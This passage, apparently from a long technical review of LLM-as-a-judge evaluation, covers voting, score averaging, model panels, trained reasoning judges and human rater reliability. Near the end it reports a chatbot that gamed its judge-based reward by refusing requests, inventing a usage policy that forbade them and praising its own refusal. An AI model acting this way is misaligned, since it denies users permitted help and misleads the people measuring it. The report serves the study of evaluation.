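| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.966 |

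Taking seven votes instead of one added between 0.007 and 0.013, which wasn't significant. One call to GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort reaches 0.760 and costs 3.95 dollars per 1,000 decisions, while seven calls without reasoning reach only 0.714 and cost about 22.50 dollars.

Voting only removes errors that vary from run to run, and a judge that misreads a criterion will usually misread it the same way each time. If each run of a judge had an independent 80% chance of being right about every conversation, a majority vote of seven runs would be right 96.7% of the time. Suppose instead that the judge is always right about 73% of conversations, always wrong about 17%, and right 70% of the time about the other 10%. A single run is still right 80% of the time, but seven votes raise this only to 81.7%, and no number of votes can raise it past 83%. Frohn's judges are close to this second case.

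The temperature 0 column is puzzling because a judge should usually give the same verdict there as it gives most often at temperature 1. Yet GPT-5.4 Nano scored only 0.564 at temperature 0, against 0.761 for its majority verdict at temperature 1. Frohn reports that sampling was significantly more accurate but doesn't explain why, and some other difference between the runs may be responsible. Anyone who compared one call at temperature 0 with seven votes at temperature 1 would wrongly attribute nearly all of that gain to voting.

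Voting may help more with judges that reason at length, because their reasoning can differ each time. Frohn didn't test this, partly because repeated calls at high effort are expensive. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs agreed better with human judgements than a single run did on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it beat even the best of the three runs. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested how well judges rank answers by whether they follow instructions. Using three votes raised the reasoning model GLM-4.6's Kendall's tau on individual instructions from 0.422 to 0.460. Switching its reasoning off lowered tau to 0.284, so reasoning improved its rankings far more than the two extra votes did.

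### Averaging a numerical score

Numerical scores gain more from repetition, because an average, like G-Eval's weighted score, keeps differences that a majority vote discards. How much averaging helps depends on how similar the runs are. If a single run has a correlation of $r_1$ with human ratings, and any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the average of $n$ runs has a correlation with human ratings of

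$$r_n = r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

Averaging several runs shrinks the random part of the score but not the part that all runs share. With $r_1$ = 0.5 and $\rho$ = 0.6, averaging five runs gives 0.61, and the limit with infinitely many runs is 0.65. With $\rho$ = 0.95, five runs give 0.51 and the limit is 0.513.

The formula fits Yamauchi and colleagues' results for GPT-4o well. With an agreement of about 0.91 between the five scores and a starting correlation of 0.636 at temperature 0, it predicts about 0.66 for the average of five, and the measured value was 0.664. (This is only a rough check, since their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha and the starting value wasn't a sampled score.)

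*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that a GPT-5 judge matched the average opinion of a group of participants about as well as two randomly chosen participants did. Here too, averaging several runs of the judge brought only modest gains, while averaging more people helped substantially. Each new run mostly repeats the previous one, so it adds less information than another person with a different view.

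Rewording the prompt is one way to make the runs differ. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined scores from several paraphrases of the same prompt and measured Pearson's *r* with human scores on three datasets:

| Dataset | Majority | Average | More than half must agree | Same, with the average as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
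| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The paper favours the third method, which accepts a score only if more than half of the prompts produced it. But this method drops the texts on which the prompts disagree, which are probably the hard ones. The fallback method keeps them, and it did worse than a plain average on two of the three datasets, so the average is the better choice when every text needs a score.

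For a yes-or-no criterion, the average is the share of yes votes. When the developer needs a decision, this becomes a majority vote, so 4 out of 7 and 7 out of 7 both count as a yes. The share is still useful for ranking texts or choosing which ones a person should check.

### Finding the first mistake in a solution

The best evidence for giving a judge more compute comes from mathematics. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first paragraph with an error, if any. The judge has to identify that paragraph or report that the solution has no errors.

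The researchers added computation in two ways. They ran the judge eight times on the whole solution and took the majority verdict, or they had it examine each step in a separate call. Since the solutions had 7.6 steps on average, the two methods cost about the same. The researchers also combined them. These are the average F1 scores, which fall when a judge misses an error, names the wrong paragraph or raises a false alarm:

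| Judge | One pass | Eight votes | Step by step | Step by step, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Every judge improved with each method, and examining the steps separately beat voting every time. Combining the methods raised three of these judges, none of them trained for evaluation, from below a specialised 72-billion-parameter model (78.3) to well above it. However, the combined method takes about 60 calls to judge one solution with eight votes on every step.

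Part of the gain comes from dividing up the task rather than from long reasoning. The score of Qwen 2.5 32B, an ordinary model, rose from 45.0 to 60.0 when it judged step by step. The gains were also larger on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B rose from 67.7 in one pass to 72.5 with votes and 75.0 step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it fell from 83.9 in one pass to 82.2 with votes and 80.3 step by step.

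One reason votes helped here and not at Khan Academy may be that there were more possible verdicts. Wrong votes on a yes-or-no question all go to the same answer, but in a solution with eight paragraphs they can be spread across several paragraphs. If three of eight runs correctly name paragraph 4 and the other five each name a different paragraph, the correct answer wins even though most runs were wrong. The judges also reasoned at length about problems with a definite answer, so their mistakes were more likely to differ between runs.

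The researchers then used the judges to choose among several solutions to the same problem. With about the same total computation, a reasoning judge choosing from 8 solutions led to better final answers, by 4.3% to 6.6%, than a judge that scored without reasoning and chose from 64. The best results came from averaging a score for the whole solution with a score based on its steps. Judging step by step accepted few wrong solutions but rejected more correct ones than judging the whole solution did.

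All of this concerns mathematics and code, as the researchers acknowledge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the approach to choosing among an agent's attempts at long tasks, and combines repeated evaluation with finer scales and separate criteria. Neither paper is evidence that sixty calls would bring a fluency score closer to human ratings.

### Panels of different models

If a judge repeats its own mistakes, a different model might not share them. In 2024, *Replacing Judges with Juries* tested a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, against GPT-4. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the panel's verdict was the majority. These are the values of Cohen's kappa with human verdicts:

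| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost seven to eight times less at then-current prices. But it was barely better than its best member, and slightly worse on HotpotQA. The prompt also made GPT-4 a weak baseline. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 reasoned too much and brought in outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, though the same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.

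The panel did better at ranking chatbots. Here the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged them because three judges often produced no majority. The panel's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes, compared with 0.730 for the panel's best member and 0.667 for GPT-4. Using a panel also reduces the effect of each judge's bias toward its own answers.

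Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel adds. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The yardstick was the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar{\phi}$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

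independent votes. This is the fraction under the root in the formula for averaging, with the correlation between errors in place of the correlation between runs. The average here was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never take the panel past 2.6.

| Test set | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
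| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench has its own labels. Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent similar errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of all. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. When the judges wrote a chain of thought first, the correlation between their errors rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

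The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because a developer can only find the best judge by testing all of them on labelled items. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. A panel is a reasonable protection against picking a bad judge when there are no labels, but with a few hundred human labels it makes more sense to find the best judge and use it alone.

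*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found only small gains from panels. The median of four judges beat the most accurate single judge by at most 2.8 points.

Careful selection can improve a panel somewhat. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with their five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. This made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more diverse by their measure and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge that makes different mistakes can add more to a panel than a strong one that repeats the mistakes of the others. Finding such replacements also requires labelled items.

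Panels did better in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating experiment, where the task was to get the average score right. Averaging the scores of three judges that used different models, and often different prompts and scales, brought the average score 37% closer to the human average for sentiment and 35% closer for toxicity. With the same prompt and scale for all three, the improvements were 28% and 19%. Adding a second judge helped most, and judges beyond the third added little. Averaging can cancel errors when one model scores too high and another too low, but this doesn't mean the panel ranks individual sentences better.

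### Mean or median

Averaging works best when the judges' errors are random, and works badly when one judge fails consistently, for instance by refusing to assess medical texts and giving them the lowest score. If two judges score such a text 4 and the third gives it a 1, the mean is 3 and the median is 4. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that adding more judges doesn't remove this kind of error from the mean as long as the share of failing judges stays the same, and replaces the mean with an estimate that resists outliers. It also confirms that the plain mean is the better choice when the errors are only noise.

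*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' verdicts because its scores come from many yes-or-no decisions. When the verdicts on a point are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, the majority verdict, while the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave. If one judge comes from the same company as the model under test, the benchmark excludes it and averages the other two.

The median of three whole-number scores from 1 to 5 is also a whole number, so the ties come back. In Yamauchi and colleagues' results, the mean also agreed with people better than the median did. A developer might therefore use the mean by default and switch to the median for panels where one judge sometimes fails outright.

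A developer can also use disagreement within a panel to choose which items people should review first. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and their verdict was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Even the unanimous verdicts were wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges had been independent.

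## Judges trained to reason before they score

Votes and panels add to the cost of every score, whereas training is a one-time cost that might teach a small, cheap judge to reason well enough to need only one run. Developers have tried two methods: training the judge to imitate written critiques, and rewarding it when its own reasoning leads to the right score.

### Learning from GPT-4's critiques

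Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) give an early example of imitation in *Prometheus*. They wrote 50 rubrics, had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, and had it write 20 instructions for each. GPT-4 then wrote five responses to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, along with feedback justifying the score. They trained Llama 2 13B on these 100,000 examples to write the feedback before the score. Nobody rated the responses, so each label is the score GPT-4 wrote the response to match.

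On a sample of 45 rubrics, the trained judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human ratings, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. But the sample was small, and part of it came from a test set built the same way as the training data. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.47 for the same judge on all of Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, where the reference scores come from GPT-4 or people.

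### One training step, from a pair to two scores

A judge trained to imitate GPT-4's critiques learns to write like GPT-4, whether or not its own critiques lead to the right score. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the judge for reaching the right judgment. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in *J1* to train Llama models on 22,000 pairs of answers, without human labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, so its answer was plausible but worse for the original instruction. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was an incorrect one.

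These pairs only show which answer is better, but they can still train a pointwise scorer. Take the question of what 17% of 2,350 is, with 399.5 as the better answer and 389.5 as the worse one. One training step goes like this (the scores are invented):

1. The pair becomes two prompts, each with the question and one answer.
2. The judge reasons about each answer and gives it a score from 0 to 10. It does this several times, say four, and its scores for the better and worse answer are 8 and 5, 7 and 7, 6 and 8, and 9 and 3.
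3. An attempt earns 1 if the better answer got the higher score and 0 otherwise. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1.
4. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here both are 0.5, so the results are +1, −1, −1 and +1.
5. An update to the model makes the reasoning and scores of the first and last attempts more probable, and those of the other two less probable.

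If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the differences are zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The reward also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Scoring the answers 9 and 3 earns the same reward as scoring them 3 and 2, so this training doesn't teach the judge to give an 8 when people would give an 8.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used labelled scores in the reward. Their judge scores two answers in one prompt. It earns 2 points for ranking them in the right order and loses 1.5 for the wrong order. It earns another point if both scores match the labels exactly, or 0.6 if they are close. Without these extra points for the scores, F1 on human labels fell from 75.1 to 70.4.

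### Pointwise results from pairwise labels

The table shows the percentage of answer pairs in which J1's pointwise judges scored the better answer higher, and the percentage in which they gave both answers the same score. In PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, the better answer is the correct one, so neither benchmark measures agreement with people.

| Judge | PPE Correctness, right | PPE Correctness, tied | JudgeBench, right | JudgeBench, tied |
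|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
| J1 8B | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| J1 70B | 65.0 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 16.6 |

Most of the 11 points that the 8B judge gains from training on both benchmarks come from breaking ties. If a tie counts as half correct, the gain is 3 points on PPE Correctness (55.5 to 58.5) and 2 on JudgeBench (59.8 to 61.7). A weighted mean score also breaks ties and needs no training.

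Whitehouse and colleagues report that the pointwise 8B judge outperforms the pairwise one, which got only 39.1% of PPE Correctness pairs right in both answer orders. When accuracy is instead averaged over the two orders, the pairwise judge scored 58.8%, about the same as the pointwise judge with half credit for ties. At 70B, the figures are 72.6% for pairwise and 71.9% for pointwise. The pointwise judge wrote 300 to 400 tokens per answer, or 600 to 800 per pair, compared with about 500 per pair for the pairwise judge.

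### Pairwise results

J1's main judges see both answers and choose one. Training the 70B judge to reason raised its accuracy at picking the correct answer from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness. The training barely improved its accuracy at predicting what people prefer, which rose from 65.9% to 66.3% on PPE Preference, a set of 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The 8B judge improved more on PPE Preference, from 56.4% to 60.3%.

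Chen, Hu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and the same base model, Qwen2.5 7B. On human labels, F1 was 68.0 with fine-tuning and 75.1 with reinforcement learning. On GPT-4's labels, where the test resembled the training data, the gap was much smaller (83.1 against 84.7). The gains on human labels were larger in categories with more questions that called for reasoning, though there were only five categories. Adding a small reward for exceeding 120 tokens lowered F1 to 71.3, so longer reasoning wasn't the cause of the gains. Because the comparison changes both the training method and the reasoning, it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

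In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for judging the question at hand, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. They call it pointwise because each answer gets its own score, although the answers share a prompt. They first trained the model on its own critiques, keeping those that led to the right result and dropping questions that were too easy. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the model gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

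They also trained a reward model that outputs only a number, using the same base model, Gemma 2 27B, and all the compatible data. The table gives accuracy in percent. RMB is another benchmark of labelled answers.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
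| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The averages are close, but results on individual benchmarks differ widely in both directions. The model that wrote nothing predicted the votes in PPE Preference better than DeepSeek-GRM did, even when DeepSeek-GRM was run 32 times. It was also better on PPE Correctness, where reasoning ought to help most. Perhaps writing a critique based on general principles works less well than working out the answer.

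In the last row, a second trained model predicts which critiques are sound, and only the half it rates higher count. Training did make repeated runs more useful. Going from one sampled run to eight raised DeepSeek-GRM's average by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 for a judge without this training. But the single sampled run scored 67.9, two points below the temperature 0 run in the table, so the gain over the best single run is less than 2.7 points.

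Removing the principles but keeping the critiques lowered the average from 69.9 to 67.5, so the drop measures the value of stating criteria first. Stating criteria also helped in the prompting experiments, where it mattered more than reasoning.

### A loss that treats 4 as close to 5

Ordinary fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the label is 5. One judge assigns 90% probability to "5" and 10% to "4", and another assigns 90% to "5" and 10% to "1". Cross-entropy is the same for both, though the second judge's mistake is much worse. Their mean scores are 4.9 and 4.6, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16.

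Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, add this squared error to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda\Big(\sum_s p(s \mid x, r)\,s - y\Big)^2 - \log p(r, y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the written reasoning, $y$ the labelled score, and $\lambda$ a weight, normally 1. The sum is the mean score after reasoning. The last term trains the model to write the reasoning and give the labelled score.

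They trained judges on the Prometheus data with and without reasoning, which makes this one of the few clean tests of reasoning in a trained pointwise judge. The table gives Pearson's *r*, averaged over four test sets. (The headings for *r* and rho seem to be swapped in the paper's Llama results, and the figures here allow for that.)

| Base model | Loss and score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
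|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Cross-entropy, written score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Mistral 7B | Squared error added, mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cross-entropy, written score | 0.567 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Squared error added, mean score | 0.642 | 0.675 |

Reasoning helped in every row, but changing the loss and using the mean helped more. A Mistral judge trained with the new loss to write only a score had a higher correlation (0.623) than one trained with the old loss to reason first (0.557). The reference scores again come from GPT-4 or people, and GPT-4 wrote the training labels, so these correlations partly measure how well a judge imitates GPT-4.

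Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3 models. They trained the judges to predict the 0-to-9 scores that a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had given to single answers. Some were trained only on the scores, while others were also trained on the larger model's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. Before training, reasoning clearly improved agreement with GPT-OSS-120B in all but the smallest model, which often skipped its reasoning. After training, the difference was much smaller. Apparently, a judge can learn much of another judge's standard from the scores alone.

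### Does the score distribution survive the reasoning?

An explanation usually narrows the score distribution, so taking the mean adds little. TRACT addresses this through its choice of training text. GPT-4 wrote its feedback to fit a score it already had, so the feedback nearly reveals the score. A judge trained on that feedback learns to give whatever score the explanation implies. Such a judge's typical error was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's explanations of the training examples and 0.63 points when it used its own explanations.

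Chiang and colleagues therefore train in two stages. The first judge, trained on GPT-4's feedback, writes a new explanation and score for every example. The researchers discard the score, pair the explanation with the original label, and train a fresh copy of the base model on these pairs. Some of the explanations point to a 3 when the label is 4, so the new judge can learn how much weight to give its own reasoning. Its typical error was 0.45 points, whether it used the training explanations or its own.

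These are the average correlations for Mistral judges that reason:

| Explanations in training | Loss | Score used | Pearson's *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Written digit | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | Squared error added | Mean | 0.556 |
| The judge's own | Cross-entropy | Written digit | 0.521 |
| The judge's own | Cross-entropy | Mean | 0.617 |
| The judge's own | Squared error added | Mean | 0.650 |

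With GPT-4's explanations, combining the new loss with the mean brought no improvement, as one would expect if the probabilities had collapsed onto one digit. With the judge's own explanations, the mean beat the written digit by 0.096, so the probabilities still carried information after the reasoning. The judge sampled its digit at temperature 1, which exaggerates the gap because a random draw from a wide distribution is a noisy score. The evidence is also indirect, since the results are correlations and don't measure the distribution's width. Still, TRACT seems to succeed where an ordinary explanation prompt failed for small judges, because its mean score after reasoning is better than the mean score without reasoning.

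Squared error alone doesn't guarantee a sensible distribution. If the label is 3, splitting the probability evenly between 2 and 4 gives a mean of 3 and zero error. The log term prevents this by rewarding probability on 3.

### Rewarding the mean instead of the digit

TRACT trains its judge on every explanation the judge wrote, good or bad. *REAL*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, starts from a TRACT judge and uses reinforcement learning to favour better explanations. A simple right-or-wrong reward works poorly here. If the label is 5, an explanation that leads the judge to give "5" a 90% probability gets the same reward as one that leads to 80%, because the judge writes a 5 either way. *REAL* instead bases the reward on the squared error of the judge's mean score, plus a term for the probability of the correct score.

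This reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so it changes as the model learns, and the usual update formula is incomplete. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The first term makes explanations with high rewards more probable. The second adjusts the score that follows a given explanation, which is roughly what TRACT already does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that the prediction with the smallest expected squared error has the highest possible Pearson correlation, so the reward suits the measure.

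With Mistral 7B, *REAL* reports an average correlation of 0.632 for its own runs of TRACT, 0.641 after reinforcement learning with the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.679 with its full method. Applying squared error to the written digit gave only 0.634, so using the probabilities in the reward matters. Without the second term, the method still reached 0.673, so nearly all of the gain came from selecting better explanations. The largest judge, Qwen3 32B, reached 0.710.

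*REAL* may narrow the score distribution again. The model's uncertainty about its next token fell steadily during training, and in a sample output the mean score is 4.99 and the most probable score is 5. Averaging ten runs raised the correlation by only 0.002. Repeated sampling also barely changed TRACT's results, so a developer can run either judge once rather than pay for extra runs.

### Criteria unlike the training data

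The averages combine one familiar test with three less familiar ones. Feedback Bench has new rubrics and instructions, but GPT-4 produced it in the same way as the training data. The other three contain answers from real chatbots. These are the values of Pearson's *r* for Mistral 7B, with the first two rows from Chiang and colleagues and the others from Zhang, Chen and colleagues:

| Judge | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench |
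|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, squared error | 0.932 | 0.509 | 0.567 | 0.483 |
| TRACT | 0.931 | 0.518 | 0.593 | 0.555 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.937 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.529 |
| *REAL* | 0.932 | 0.560 | 0.633 | 0.593 |

Every judge does far worse outside the familiar test. A developer who saw only the first column would expect near-perfect scores and see no reason to add reasoning, since the judge without it does just as well there. Reasoning helps only on the other sets, especially MT-Bench. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are similar, with no gain on Feedback Bench or FLASK but a large gain on Vicuna Bench (0.541 to 0.650). Perhaps a judge can memorize how GPT-4 scores its own examples, but has to apply the rubric when the answers look different.

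These small judges are weak on newer material, even after training. On ArenaHard 2.0, a set of difficult user prompts, the *REAL* version of Mistral agreed with GPT-4.1 on 81 to 98 of 750 items, depending on which model had written the answers. TRACT agreed on 56 to 85.

Trained judges can also fail when used to train other models. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained chatbots using their judges' scores as the reward. With judges that didn't reason, the chatbots' rewards kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same answers began to fall. With reasoning judges, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose too, partly because a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and praise its own refusal. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, and the chatbot beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. The two kinds of judge had shown similar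 agreement on a fixed test set, so that test gave little warning of these problems.

### Training costs and running costs

Training a small judge takes fairly little compute. TRACT took about 100 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). *REAL* adds about 100 GPU-hours for a 7B model, or takes about 500 for a 32B one. Reasoning accounts for much of the compute in some setups. A judge took roughly 80 to 160 GPU-hours without reasoning and 800 to 1,500 with it, based on the hours that Liu, Yu and colleagues report, and reasoning improved agreement slightly.

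At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the 200 GPU-hours needed to train a 7B *REAL* judge cost $400. At the list prices used earlier, $400 pays for about eight SummEval runs with reasoning on GPT-6.2 Sol, or more than 160 on Claude Haiku 5.5. Running the trained judge also costs money, and new criteria may need new labels. Training would therefore save money compared with the cheapest commercial judges only at a very large scale.

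A developer may also want to train a judge because the model stays the same until the developer changes it, and because its score probabilities are always available, which isn't true of many commercial reasoning models. But the published comparisons are mostly with older models such as GPT-4, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show whether a trained 7B judge agrees with people better than a cheap model from late 2026. A sensible place to start is the version that writes only a score and uses the mean. With Mistral, it reached 0.623, compared with TRACT's 0.650, without a second round of training, and it produces only one output token per score.

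## How disagreement among people limits the measure

People give the same text different scores, and no judge can predict differences that are random. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings therefore can't improve all the way to 1.

### Why a perfect judge falls short of 1

A summary's true coherence here means the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of suitable people. One person's rating is this average plus an error; the person may be strict, for example, or may have missed a sentence. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences in true coherence. If reliability is 0.49, then 49% of the variation comes from those differences and 51% from error.

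The attenuation formula, a standard result in the statistics of testing, gives the correlation a study should expect to see:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_j}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation without any random error, $R_h$ is the reliability of the human ratings, and $R_j$ is the reliability of the judge's scores. For a perfect judge, $r_{\text{true}}$ and $R_j$ are both 1, so if human reliability is 0.49, the maximum correlation with the ratings is √0.49, or 0.70. A judge with a correlation of 0.60 against the same ratings has reached 86% of that maximum.

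The correlation between two people's ratings estimates $R_h$ if their errors are independent and about equally large. In this example it would be 0.49. The ceiling is the square root of this correlation, 0.70. A judge whose correlation with a person's ratings is 0.55 predicts them better than another person does, but is still well below the ceiling.

Errors that people share are a different problem. If every rater favours long summaries, the formula treats that preference as part of the true quality, and a judge that ignores length gets a lower agreement score.

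### What more raters change

Averaging people's ratings works like averaging a judge's runs. If one rating has reliability $R$, the average of $n$ has

$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}$$

The last column shows what happens to an imperfect judge, one whose correlation would be 0.80 if the human ratings had no errors.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Observed correlation of the imperfect judge |
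|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The judge is the same in every row, so correlations from datasets with different numbers of raters can't be compared directly.

The ceiling varies a lot between real datasets. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports average correlations between annotators of 0.41 for the quality of prompts, 0.74 for SummEval and 0.77 for features of skin lesions. The ceilings would be about 0.64, 0.86 and 0.88 against a single rater, and SummEval's would be 0.95 against the average of its three experts. But SummEval's 0.74 pools all four criteria, so part of it may come from raters agreeing that some criteria deserve higher scores than others. The ceiling for one criterion, among summaries of the same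 article, is probably lower.

### When a gain of 0.02 means nothing

The choice of texts adds another kind of error. Suppose two versions of a judge each have a correlation of about 0.5 with people and 0.9 with each other, as two settings of one model might. With 100 texts, the difference between their correlations with people must be at least about 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level. A difference of 0.02 needs about 1,400 texts, and one of 0.01 needs about 5,700. If the two versions have a correlation of only 0.7 with each other, a difference of 0.02 needs about 4,100. Even with that many texts, a study would miss a real difference of the corresponding size about half the time.

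These figures assume independent texts. SummEval includes multiple summaries of the same article, and a judge that misreads an article may misjudge several of its summaries, so the real uncertainty is larger. Given this uncertainty, the gains of about 0.02 from G-Eval's evaluation steps and weighting are borderline on SummEval. On Topical-Chat's 360 responses, a gain of that size would be very weak evidence of improvement.

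Adding raters also brings the measured gain from reasoning closer to the true gain. If reasoning raised the true correlation by 0.05, the measured gain would be about 0.035 with one rater at reliability 0.49 and 0.045 with five such raters.

### Consistent scores can be consistently wrong

A judge that gives every long summary a 5 for coherence is perfectly consistent with itself, but its scores aren't valid because they measure length.

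Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people. They first check the judge without human ratings, by adding typos, line breaks or synonyms to its prompt. A statistical model then estimates the quality of each text implied by the judge's scores, and how much of the variation in those estimates is not due to measurement error. They compare the judge with people only if it passes this stage.

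On Topical-Chat, adding chain of thought to an already detailed prompt made Llama 4 Maverick's scores steadier across rewordings on four of five criteria, but made GPT-4o-mini's less steady on all five. The share of variation not due to measurement error barely improved overall.

Agreement between different judges is better evidence than one judge's agreement with itself, but judges can share a mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 judges, including 15 models and 27 variants with extra training or examples. The main comparison with people uses five of the models and 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. The table gives average correlations between pairs.

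| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the last two rubrics, which the paper classes as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level between two people. On task quality, which concerns requirements a rater can check, the figure was 88%. Calling hallucinations subjective is debatable, and one checkable rubric is weak evidence for a general rule. The gap between the judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

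Noise in the human ratings can't explain the whole gap between judges and people. Dividing each judge's correlation by the square root of the correlation between two people corrects for that noise and gives about 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for linguistic acceptability and 0.40 for hallucinations.

### The matched comparison, and why panels fell short

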